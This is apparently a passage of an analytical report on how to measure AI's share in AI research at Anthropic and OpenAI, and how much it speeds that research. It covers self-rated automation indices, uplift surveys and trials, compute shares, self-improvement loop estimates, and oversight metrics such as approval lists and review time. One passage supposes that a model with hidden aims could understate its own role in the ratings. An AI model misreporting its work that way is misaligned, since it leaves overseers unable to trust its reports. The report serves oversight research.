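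METR spent months studying research at Anthropic, with access to internal data and staff. It concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to a post by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That agrees with the index, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers cannot examine much of the basis for the conclusion.

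McCandlish also promised that Anthropic would, in the following weeks, publish its own analysis of the speed of its progress. He was discussing whether the research goes faster, which is a separate question from how much of it AI does.

### Sources of error in the index

Claude is rating work that Claude did. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* lists this among the difficulties that Anthropic acknowledges, along with the lack of standard methods for such measurements. A model may judge its own contributions generously, or treat an agent's confident description of finished work as proof that the agent did it alone. A model with hidden aims, however, would have a reason to understate its role. There is no evidence that Claude did this, but an indicator meant to warn of such models should not depend on their honesty.

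A modest bias in Claude's ratings would matter. If the August figures are 26% at AL4 and 64% at AL3, but Claude wrongly rates one in ten pieces of AL3 work as AL4, the true figures are about 19% at AL4 and 71% at AL3. The boundary between the two levels is also hard to judge from records, because it depends on whether a person directed the agent closely or just supervised it, and a chat message may not show which.

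The February figure is some evidence against this explanation. If Claude had always rated too generously, that figure should also have been too high, yet it was below 1%. But this reasoning holds only if February included plenty of AL3 work for Claude to misrate, and if Anthropic used the same model and instructions for both months. Anthropic could have done so, since it almost certainly rated the February work retrospectively. Epoch AI didn't publish the scale until June, and Campbell describes Anthropic's chart as going back to August 2025.

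The Slack records are another weakness. A decision that two researchers reach over lunch may leave no trace, while an agent can leave a written account of every step, so the records could make AI's part look larger than it is. They could also make it look smaller if staff mention only unusual work and no longer discuss the routine jobs they hand to agents. If staff began asking agents to post progress reports on Slack between February and August, the index could rise simply because AI's work had become easier to see.

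The share also depends on how the work is weighted, as it did for the invented laboratory. If 26% is a plain count of pieces of work, and each piece at AL4 would take a person half as long as each of the others, the AL4 share by human hours is 15%. If each would take twice as long, the share is 41%. Neither counting pieces nor weighting them by hours gives extra weight to the few decisions that matter most.

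None of these faults easily explains the whole increase, because even on the least favourable of these assumptions the share rose from below 1% in February to well over 10% by August. The direction and rough size of the change are therefore more trustworthy than the figure of 26%, provided that Anthropic measured both months in the same way. People could test this directly by rating a random sample of the same records without seeing Claude's ratings, and outsiders could do some of that rating.

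Comparisons with later readings will also need care, because Anthropic expects its figures to shift if developers agree to slow down together. A fall in the index could then result from policy, even if what the models can do had not changed.

### OpenAI's research intern

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The system works under human direction, and people still set the research priorities. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

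This claim concerns what a system can do, while Anthropic's index concerns how much of the company's work AI does. A company could have an AI research intern and hardly use it. Another could have 26% of its work at AL4, all in tasks of an hour or two, but no system that could manage several days of research. The definition also does not correspond to a single level on Epoch AI's scale. "Under human direction" could describe a system at AL3, which needs close direction along the way, or one at AL4, which finishes a task from a single broad request and then waits for approval.

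OpenAI's measurements suggest that people still help its agents a great deal. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, September 2026) reports that over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. This is consistent with the definition, since an intern also gets help, but it rules out reading the announcement as a claim that AI can do such research alone.

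The figure covers only successful tasks. If agents attempted 100 tasks and succeeded at 60, 33 of them with help, they completed 27 without help. That is 45% of the successes but 27% of the attempts, and the second percentage is more useful to a manager deciding whether to leave an agent alone with a task. If the hours are those a person would need, the tasks are also shorter than the few days in the definition, since even the longest would fill one working day. Agents would probably need help with an even larger share of longer tasks, because there are more chances for something to go wrong.

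The count of interventions also mixes different kinds of help. One agent may need only a password, while another may need a researcher to explain that its whole approach is mistaken. If OpenAI reported these two kinds of help separately each month, readers could see whether people were still contributing judgement.

### Agents and researchers

A company can also measure resources by counting its running agents, its staff and its spending, which doesn't require deciding who deserves credit for each piece of work. These counts are more objective than ratings but less closely related to how much the company relies on AI.

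In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint. The total is probably higher, because the count covers only one platform. If that number held all month, the agents would have worked about 22 million hours (30,000 × 24 × 31). That is as many hours as about 140,000 full-time employees would work, at 160 hours a month each.

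The number of agents running depends on how engineers organise the work as well as on how much research AI does, so it doesn't mean that Claude did the work of 140,000 people. An agent may spend hours waiting for an experiment to finish, or repeating a mistake. Staff may also set ten agents to the same problem and keep the best answer, which raises the count tenfold for one result. Some agents start other agents to handle parts of a job.

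Mint also reports that Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions that month, mainly as part of its monitoring. If they came from the same agents, each agent made about 45 decisions an hour. That rate shows that the agents were active, but not how much of their work was useful. A company could make the count more informative by reporting how many agent-hours lead to results that staff accept. It should also publish the count each month, since a single figure can't show a trend.

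Another indicator is the number of researchers a company employs. If AI replaces researchers, a company might do the same research with fewer people, or much more research with the same number. But AI can also make each researcher more valuable, which gives the company a reason to hire, so a growing staff is weak evidence against automation. Frontier developers have also been growing quickly for other reasons, such as new products and large investments, and this growth could hide a fall in the number of researchers each project needs.

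The mix of research staff may reveal more than the total. Suppose a company's research staff stays at 2,000, but the number of engineers who write and run experiments falls from 1,200 to 700 and the number of people who choose directions and check results rises from 800 to 1,300. The total would not show this large change in the work. Job titles are an imperfect guide to the mix, because a "research engineer" may switch from writing code to supervising agents without a change of title. A survey of how staff spend their time would show the change sooner.

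### Computing power for research and for safety

Agents need computing power, so a developer's records of computing use can show how much of it goes to work done by AI. Developers mainly use computing power to train models, run research experiments, run agents for their staff and serve customers. The share used to run agents for staff is the most direct sign of how much a developer relies on AI, but it can mislead. It could fall because a newer model does the same work with less computing power, or rise because researchers move to a larger model that uses more computing power but does little more work.

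Anthropic has published one part of this breakdown. Mint reports that safety work received about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026. For the part that Anthropic classes as AI-driven, the share was about 12%. Ghaffary describes the figures as a range of 6 to 12% for "safety monitoring", but Mint and Business Today both refer to safety work in general, which is a wider category.

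If the AI-driven part is a subset of the whole, the two percentages also imply that it used no more than about half of the computing power for research that week. If that total was 100 units, safety work used 6. Had AI-driven research used 60 units, 12% of that would be 7.2 units of safety work, more than the total for safety. If it used 25 units, 3 went to safety work, and the other 3 units of safety work were 4% of the remaining 75.

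So at most half of the computing power went to AI-driven research, although AI did large parts of more than 90% of the work. Both figures can be true because a single training run can occupy thousands of chips for weeks, whereas the many tasks around it need far less computing power. A company can therefore look heavily or moderately automated depending on whether someone measures its work or its computing power. The computing figure also depends heavily on what Anthropic counts as AI-driven research, for instance whether it includes an experiment that an agent wrote but a person launched.

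The figures also imply that the AI-driven share of computing was twice as high in safety research as in research as a whole, whatever the total amount of AI-driven computing. This fits the hope that agents can speed up safety research, but it may only mean that the largest training runs, which count mainly towards capabilities, were not AI-driven.

One week is a small sample. Suppose safety work uses 6 of 100 units of computing power in an ordinary week, and the next week a large training run raises the total to 150. The safety share falls to 4%, even though the amount used for safety hasn't changed. Anthropic calls its estimates conservative, according to Business Today, and notes that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on computing power. A low share could therefore understate the safety effort, while a high share could come from large experiments that taught the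 company little. A better record would give the amount of computing power as well as the share, cover every week, and state what counts as safety. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests, for example, could count as safety work or product development.

### The capital share

The last measure compares what a company spends on machines with what it spends on people. It comes from Chan and colleagues' list of metrics:

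capital share = cost of computing for research ÷ total cost of research

As AI replaces researchers, the company spends less of its budget on salaries and more on running models, so the capital share rises. If AI did all of the research, the share would approach 100%. The measure is attractive because it requires no ratings and uses figures that a finance department already has.

AI research required heavy spending on computing before any of it was automated, so a company's capital share can change for reasons unrelated to automation. Suppose a company spends $6 billion on computing and $2 billion on research staff in one year, which gives a capital share of 75%. If $2 billion of the computing paid for a large training run that the company does not repeat, the next year it spends $4 billion on computing and the same amount on staff. Its capital share falls to 67%, even though AI does exactly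 as much of the research as before.

Real automation may move the capital share by less than the 8 points that one cancelled training run does. Suppose the same company spent $0.5 billion of its original $6 billion in capital spending on running agents, then tripled that to $1.5 billion and kept all of its staff. Its capital share would rise by 3 points, from 75% to 78% ($7 billion out of $9 billion). If the agents also replaced a quarter of the staff budget, the share would reach 82%. Higher pay for researchers would lower the share, again without any change in what AI does.

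The company should therefore separate large training runs from its other computing costs. In the example, leaving out the $2 billion run gives a share of 67% in both years, which correctly shows no change. The ratio of spending on agents to spending on research staff is an even more direct measure. It starts at 25% ($0.5 billion against $2 billion) and rises to 75% when the company triples its agents.

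### What outsiders can estimate

Most of these figures exist only inside the company, and the ones that outsiders can estimate are mostly the least informative about automation.

| Measure | Can outsiders estimate it? | Possible sources |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code AI writes | No | Only the company's code records |
| Automation index | No | Only its internal work records |
| Number of agents running | No | Only its platform logs |
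| Number of researchers | Roughly | LinkedIn profiles, job advertisements, company filings |
| Computing power by purpose | Very roughly | Public information on spending and data centres |
| Safety share of computing | No | Only its records of computing use |
| Capital share | Roughly | Published accounts and estimates of staff costs |

Outsiders may soon have better financial data on Anthropic. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, cites the company's S-1, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. An S-1 includes audited accounts, which normally give total spending on research. That total can combine salaries with computing, so an outsider may have to estimate one of the two.

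Suppose the example company's accounts show $8 billion of research spending, and an analyst finds about 2,000 researchers on LinkedIn. If each costs the company $1 million a year, staff account for $2 billion and the capital share is 75%. If each costs $1.5 million, staff account for $3 billion and the share falls to 63%. The analyst's guess about pay has a larger effect on the result than tripling the number of agents did.

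## Measuring whether AI speeds the research up

A company can hand much of its research to AI without getting results sooner, because agents wait for experiments to finish and people spend the hours they save checking the agents' work. The speed-up therefore needs its own measure. Researchers call this measure uplift, and define it as the speed or output of research with AI divided by the speed or output without it. An uplift of 2 means twice as fast, and 1 means AI makes no difference. Nobody can observe the same people doing the same work both with and without AI, so one of the two figures is always an estimate.

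People use the word "uplift" for at least four quantities. Suppose an engineer writes a program in five hours with AI instead of ten. Her uplift on that task is 2. If programming takes up half of her week and nothing else changes, she finishes a week's work in three-quarters of the time, so her output rises by a third. Suppose her project needs 40 days of staff work and then 40 days of waiting for a training run. If AI cuts the staff work to 30 days, the project takes 70 days instead of 80, which is only 1.14 times as fast. The fourth quantity is how much faster the company's models improve, which also depends on whether the project was worth doing and how much computing power the company buys.

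In 2026 Anthropic reported that it was producing eight times as much code per engineer as before, and its researchers estimated that their output had quadrupled. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast as before. All three figures could be accurate, because they measure different things.

### From faster tasks to faster research

Amdahl's law, under which the unautomated work limits the speed-up, also applies when AI is fast but not instant. If AI makes a share p of the work s times faster and people do the rest at their old speed, then:

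speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

If AI makes 80% of the work 10 times faster, then of every 100 hours, 20 stay as they were and the other 80 shrink to 8. The work now takes 28 hours, a speed-up of 3.6 times. Making the same tasks 100 times faster would raise this only to 4.8, and speeding up those tasks alone could never take it past 5. Making 90% of the work 10 times faster would raise it to 5.3. Anthropic reports running into this limit: as agents produced more code, human review became a bottleneck.

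Scarce computing power lowers the figure further. Staff who design experiments 3.6 times as fast also need machines to run them on. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and the other 90% for experiments. Kwa uses a rough rule from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt to combine the two inputs:

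pace of research = (speed-up of staff)^0.55 × (growth in computing power)^0.45

If computing power stays the same, a 3.6-fold speed-up of staff makes research 2.0 times as fast. By the same rule, tripling computing power makes research 3^0.45 = 1.6 times as fast without any help from AI, so an observer who credited AI with that gain would badly overestimate its effect.

The exponents are guesses, and the result depends heavily on them. The same 3.6-fold speed-up would make research 1.5 times as fast if the exponent for staff were 0.3, and 2.8 times as fast if it were 0.8. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to estimate how far researchers can substitute for the computing power used in experiments was inconclusive. They suggest giving teams random amounts of staff and computing power, which would be expensive. A much cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they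 would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

### Working back from code

Companies already count code, so Kwa asks what Anthropic's eightfold rise in code implies for a researcher's total output. If researchers used to spend half their time on code and AI helped with nothing else, a standard economic formula gives an uplift of 8^0.5 = 2.8. The result hardly changes if code is a better or worse substitute for other work, because the eightfold rise rules out the extreme case, where research needs the two in fixed proportions. In that case, even if AI did all the programming, researchers could at most double both.

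The line count is the weak point, because developers in METR's 2025 trial added 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Dividing the eightfold rise by a middle value of 1.83 leaves a 4.4-fold rise, which gives an uplift of 1.8 to 2.1 in Kwa's more cautious model. His central estimate of the uplift is about 2.5, which corresponds to research going 1.7 times as fast under Greenblatt's rule. His METR colleague Nate Rush suspects that wordy or nearly useless code accounts for much more of the rise. If the real rise is 2.5-fold, as Rush suggests, the simple formula gives an uplift of only 1.6.

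### Asking the staff

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people from its research teams to estimate how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with having no AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median estimate was about four times as much. Limiting the question to those projects is useful because it excludes the extra work that AI has made easy. But the comparison is hard to make. One Anthropic employee had not personally written any code for about five months, and people in that position have to remember or imagine how much they would produce without AI.

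Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, since many respondents may not have thought the question through. Its other statements support this. Under Greenblatt's rule, a fourfold uplift would make research 2.1 times as fast, but in April Anthropic wrote that AI was "well short" of doubling its overall pace. Either the staff overestimated their uplift or scarce computing power held research back more than the rule assumes.

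By October, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model were estimating in informal Slack polls that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this was double what staff had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and because individual gains do not speed up a whole company by the same amount.

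Cunningham and colleagues find the size of such estimates hard to interpret but the upward trend clear. However, a company can identify a trend by comparing polls only if similar people answer the same question each time. A formal poll of 130 researchers, for example, is hard to compare with a vote on Slack.

### METR's review of the February Risk Report

Surveys matter more when a company relies on them to argue that its models are safe. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and all its weaker models posed a very low risk of causing catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR reviewed that argument in May and concluded that the report did not adequately support it.

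Much of the evidence was not public. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists internal tests of research ability, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and Anthropic's summary of results from a staff survey on model use. Anthropic gave METR additional confidential material for the review, and METR also used information from an earlier review. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave this material out of the public report.

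METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It criticised the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions, and cited its own research showing that people misjudge how much AI helps them. Even if none of 15 respondents thinks that a model can replace a researcher, as many as 18% of all staff could think so. If the only options are yes and no, someone who considers the model nearly ready gives the same answer as someone who considers it useless. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one, a mistake that matters more in a small survey.

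METR's other main objection was that Anthropic's reasoning overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. This was the most important criticism for monitoring, because METR's later study of Anthropic found that research had sped up mainly through AI assisting people.

METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low based on Anthropic's evidence alone. But it agreed, citing its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. The absence of reports is some evidence of low risk because outsiders can use Opus 4.6, but it would be almost no evidence for an unreleased model.

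METR recommended larger surveys with better framing and finer-grained answer options, and more evidence that could provide early warning of acceleration. It expected Anthropic to revise the report, and published an updated review covering the expected changes alongside its original review.

### Trials with developers

A randomised trial can measure whether AI speeds work up without relying on people's guesses about how they would have worked without it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes one that METR ran in early 2025. The 16 participants were open-source developers with an average of five years' experience on their projects. They listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could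 use AI for each task. Because they defined the tasks before the toss, AI could not improve the result just by producing longer code or splitting the work into more pieces.

The developers expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had shortened them by 20%, but the tasks had taken 19% longer. They thought they had worked 1.25 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.8) when they had worked 0.84 times as fast (1 ÷ 1.19), so they overestimated their speed by about 50%. Specialists in economics and machine learning had predicted that AI would shorten the tasks by almost 40%.

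The slowdown is weak evidence of how AI affects speed in late 2026. Most participants used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet through a code editor that fewer than half of them had tried before, and they worked on large projects they already knew well, with strict quality standards. The more lasting lesson is that people can badly misjudge their own speed.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, using newer tools, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February 2026, METR announced that the results were unreliable and that it would change the trial's design. The returning developers' tasks took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers' tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result rules out the possibility that AI had no effect.

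METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, because the study missed many of the developers and tasks that AI would have helped most. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% held back some tasks for the same reason. One participant avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it, and another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off. Developers who ran several agents struggled to report their hours because they worked on other things while the agents were running.

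An outside reanalysis supports part of this explanation. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If those were the tasks that developers withheld, their absence would have lowered the average. The developer who gained most had a speed-up of 25%, but the highest of 57 results is probably partly due to luck.

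METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, and experiments in which it sets the tasks. It could also assign each person to work either with AI or without it for the whole experiment. That would stop people from holding back particular tasks, but it would also make them more likely to refuse to join.

Frontier developers would probably face worse problems, since few of their researchers would give up AI for weeks. Cunningham and colleagues would like a randomised trial of what extra capability adds to productivity. A company could randomly assign staff to its newest internal model or the previous one, so nobody would have to work without AI. This would show whether each new model adds more to productivity than the one before, but not the total uplift from AI.

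### Computing power for a fixed score

Compute efficiency measures what the research achieves rather than how fast people work. It triples when a developer can train a model to the same score with a third of the computing power. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates of its growth, which range from threefold a year for the first stage of training to 3.5-fold or tenfold a year for the whole process. Tenfold growth is about twice as fast as threefold growth (3^2.1 ≈ 10), so the estimates of the normal rate differ by as much as the acceleration that monitors hope to detect.

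Even a precise efficiency figure would not show how much AI had contributed. Researchers usually calculate efficiency as the improvement left after accounting for extra training computing, so any error in estimating that computing carries over into the efficiency figure. Those estimates have been uncertain since 2024. Better training data can also look like a better method. Some methods improve efficiency more in large models, so a company may appear to become more efficient just by training larger ones.

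Other research inputs have been growing too. Staff numbers at frontier developers grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and the world's stock of AI chips is growing about 3.3-fold a year. If a company's efficiency gains rose from threefold to fourfold a year, AI would be only one of several possible causes.

Anthropic has a narrower test in which the AI alone produces the speed-up. It gives each new model the same code for training a small AI system and asks the model to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. Anthropic warns against reading these figures as real training speed-ups, because they depend on how much room for improvement the original code leaves. The test is better suited to comparing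 models.

### The pace of progress at Anthropic

A company can also measure how quickly its models improve, then ask how much of any change in that rate AI caused. For the first step, Anthropic has its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. An analyst compares how fast scores rise before and after a chosen date. If models gained 10 points a year before that date and 19 points a year after it, progress became 1.9 times as fast.

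For much of 2026, Anthropic reported that AI had not doubled its pace of progress. In April it wrote that the gains were mainly in engineering, not research judgement, but it did not publish its method. In August it said publicly that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same report, where Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

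For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR read the private version of the report and calculated from one of Anthropic's leading indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast. METR agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

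Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (thezvi, 2026) reports that Anthropic's September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. That minimum is consistent with Anthropic's position that it had not seen a sustained doubling, but does not rule one out. The card for the smaller Haiku 5.5 estimated a speed-up of 1.7 times.

METR's November assessment largely superseded these figures. METR found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. This figure is higher than the Haiku card's because METR included new models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz concedes that, from public models alone, one could still argue for a single jump with Mythos and no other change in pace. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the result was also sensitive to the method.

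| METR's calculation | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from other developers | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement for October 2026 | About 2 times, possibly 1.3 or 3 |

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or the company may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. METR also warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement. Progress may have been unusually slow between 2023 and 2025, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration.

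The second step, attributing the change to AI, is much less certain. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other factors were probably more important in late 2025. On that guess, if progress is 1.9 times as fast, AI is responsible for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 and would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast by itself. Anthropic could therefore be close to doubling its overall pace of progress but further from a doubling caused by AI.

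People who have seen much of the same evidence disagree about whether Anthropic has reached its own two-fold threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra thinks it has, judging from the assessment and Anthropic's policy. Anthropic told investors only that it "may imminently meet" its definition, according to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*.

Hyperdimensional also reports two criticisms of METR's work. The sceptics included David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind. Some sceptics objected that a study with so much redacted evidence lacked rigour. Others argued that spending on computing power was driving Anthropic's progress. METR's finding about computing power used for training only partly answers this second criticism, because more computing power for experiments could also speed up research.

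Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the work. In his statement, reproduced by ETV Bharat, he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them on the grounds that the redacted details could help other developers go faster. That may be a good reason to keep the details secret, but without them the public cannot test the 80% figure, which remains an expert guess.

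### Whether the speed-up can feed itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask when the loop between better AI and faster research becomes self-sustaining, meaning that progress keeps accelerating even if the company adds no staff or computing power. Their test multiplies three quantities, and the loop sustains itself if the result is greater than 1:

loop strength = return to research × gain in research effort from better AI × gain in AI capability from better methods

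They set the return to research at 1, because research effort and compute efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. Judging by past models, tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, so they set the last quantity at 6.5. The loop therefore sustains itself if each extra point on the index increases research effort by at least 15% (1 ÷ 6.5 ≈ 0.15).

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual increase by spreading the fourfold uplift from Anthropic's March poll over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. AI gave little or no clear uplift at the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This gives an increase of about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09), well below the threshold.

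The loop strength is then about 0.56. An initial gain leads to a second gain 0.56 times as large, a third 0.31 times as large, and so on. If the strength stayed constant, the gains would add up to 2.3 times the original one (1 ÷ (1 − 0.56)). So a loop that cannot sustain itself could still double the pace of progress, and METR's estimate does not show that Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold uplift is very likely an overestimate, and staff are only one input to research. Using Greenblatt's rule to reduce the uplift to 2.1 gives an increase of about 5% per point and a loop strength of 0.31. But the effect of each point appears to be growing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

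Uplift would have to be about 12-fold for the loop to reach the threshold over the same 16 points. The October polls match that figure, but they are very weak evidence. The staff polled were also using a newer internal model, probably more than 16 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which would raise the uplift needed to reach the threshold.

The loop may also weaken over time. AI might speed up only the parts of model training where results are easy to check, and some of those have limited room to improve. For example, a program that already runs at half of a chip's maximum speed can at most double its speed. The calculation also leaves out revenue, which could strengthen the loop because a company can earn more from better models and spend it on chips.

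### Naam's reading of OpenAI's data

The futurist Ramez Naam thinks the loop is much weaker. He argued in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (September 2026) that it would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which implies a strength of 0.1 to 0.2. If his measure is comparable to that of Cunningham and colleagues, AI would make progress only 1.1 to 1.25 times as fast. METR's figures imply a strength of about 0.4 (1 − 1 ÷ 1.7), which is at least twice Naam's estimate but still far below 1.

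Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises Naam's reasons: OpenAI's data showed that AI could automate only short pieces of research, each improvement in AI should speed research up less than the last, and there was no sign yet that progress had accelerated. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* later added data from Google and newer data from OpenAI. Between June and October, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's AI could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than METR's benchmark trend or the forecast *AI 2027* would predict.

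METR's later assessment directly addresses his claim that progress had not accelerated, but it relies on models he could not have known about when he made the claim. Dwarkesh Patel responds differently, arguing that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from failing at simple sums to solving famous problems within a few years, so slow progress now may not last. The comparison is weaker for research that depends on long experiments, because mathematicians do not have to wait for training runs.

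Naam's evidence is strongest against forecasts that treat benchmark tasks as ordinary work. It is weaker against the claim that AI speeds up research, because the length of the tasks AI can finish alone does not measure how much it speeds up researchers' work. An assistant that completes a hundred half-hour tasks can save a researcher more time than one that occasionally completes a two-day task.

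The two sides are partly describing different companies. Naam uses little or no Anthropic data because Anthropic has not published task records as detailed as OpenAI's, while METR's doubling comes entirely from inside Anthropic. If both companies published the length of real tasks their AI completes and their internal models' scores, readers could see whether AI is speeding up one company more than the other or whether the two measures give different results for the same company.

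## Measuring whether people still control the work

Faster research produces more work to check, but no single measurement gives the size of the gap between the oversight a company needs and the oversight that takes place. The company can judge the need by looking at what AI has permission to do and how far AI shapes major decisions. The hours staff spend reviewing AI output and the defects they miss help show how much oversight takes place.

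### What AI may do without approval

A permission list sets out which actions AI systems may take and what human approval each one needs. Chan and colleagues suggest that the list cover changing production code (the code that working systems run), launching training runs, deploying models and accessing sensitive data. For each action, the company records the default rule and any notable exceptions. Delaney and colleagues also want to know whether a model can widen its own access.

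The permission list takes little extra work, because a company already has to decide these things when it sets up its agents. It becomes an indicator when versions are compared over time. Suppose agents need approval for every training job in January, but by June only for jobs that cost more than $50,000. More work now starts without anyone's approval, so the need for oversight has probably grown. It may not have grown if agents have become much more reliable than people at choosing and running small jobs, but the list doesn't measure reliability.

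Written permissions can also differ from practice. Managers may grant exceptions freely, and people may approve requests without looking at them. An engineer who receives 60 requests a day will give each one less thought than one who receives five, even though the same rule requires "human approval" in both cases. What approval covers can change too. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, has described a series of steps in AI adoption and placed Anthropic on the third, "pushing toward" the fourth. Bodkin and colleagues recount that people at the third step intervene only in exceptional cases, and that at the fourth Claude itself starts most of the agents. A person at that step approves a goal and may never see the actions that follow.

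A company can test its list against its own records by counting exceptions and actions that lacked the required approval, and by measuring how long approvers took. If half of the approvals for 300-line changes arrive within 20 seconds, the rule is mostly a formality. Delaney and colleagues ask for one such figure, the extent to which model-written code enters production without human review.

Outsiders would struggle to compare permission lists from different companies. An entry such as "AI may edit code" is too vague to be useful, while a list of thousands of specific permissions would fit only one company's systems and could show an attacker where the controls are weak. Chan and colleagues think a short summary, such as whether AI can change production code on its own, would be less sensitive.

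### AI's part in high-stakes decisions

A person may hold the sole authority to launch a training run and still base the decision entirely on AI's work. To detect this, Chan and colleagues propose attaching a short survey to the sign-off for major decisions, such as launching or enlarging a training run, dividing computing power between teams, or deploying a model. The people who sign would mark whether AI:

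- proposed the initial options
- analysed the data behind the decision
- drafted the memo
- made a recommendation that people adopted with little change
- raised a risk that changed the decision

They would also rate how crucial AI was and describe how they oversaw it. A company might make only 20 such decisions in a quarter, so it can survey all of them. But changes in such small numbers are hard to interpret. If people adopted AI's recommendation in 4 of 20 decisions in one quarter and 7 of 20 in the next, the rise could come from a different mix of decisions.

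Researchers may be unaware of AI's part in their work, even if they don't want to play it down. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote that staff increasingly depend on models "even to perceive the world". A researcher could choose between two training methods using charts an agent made from experiments it selected, and still honestly say that a human made the choice. Asking who produced and checked the evidence would reveal more than asking who made the decision.

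The survey also can't show whether following AI's advice was wise. Anthropic ran a small test of this using 129 moments from real research sessions, each just before a researcher took a wrong turn. Its models suggested a next step, and another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion was better 64% of the time. In a separate set of 127 moments where the researcher's next move was already strong, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. These steps were much smaller decisions than a training run. A high rate of adoption could therefore mean that AI is correcting mistakes or that people are giving up better ideas of their own. A company could find out which by recording how each decision turned out some months later.

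### Time spent checking

For a more continuous record, Chan and colleagues suggest software that uses AI to classify what researchers do on their screens. It would distinguish writing code or designing experiments from directing agents, reviewing their output and fixing their mistakes. The company would report the average and median share of time spent on each activity.

These shares mean little without a measure of output. Suppose 100 researchers each spend 5 hours of a 40-hour week on review and together cover 2,000 changes, so each change gets 15 minutes. If output doubles and each researcher's review time rises to 8 hours, the share of time spent on review rises from 12.5% to 20%, but each change gets only 12 minutes. A report that gave only the share would make oversight look stronger even though each change was getting less review.

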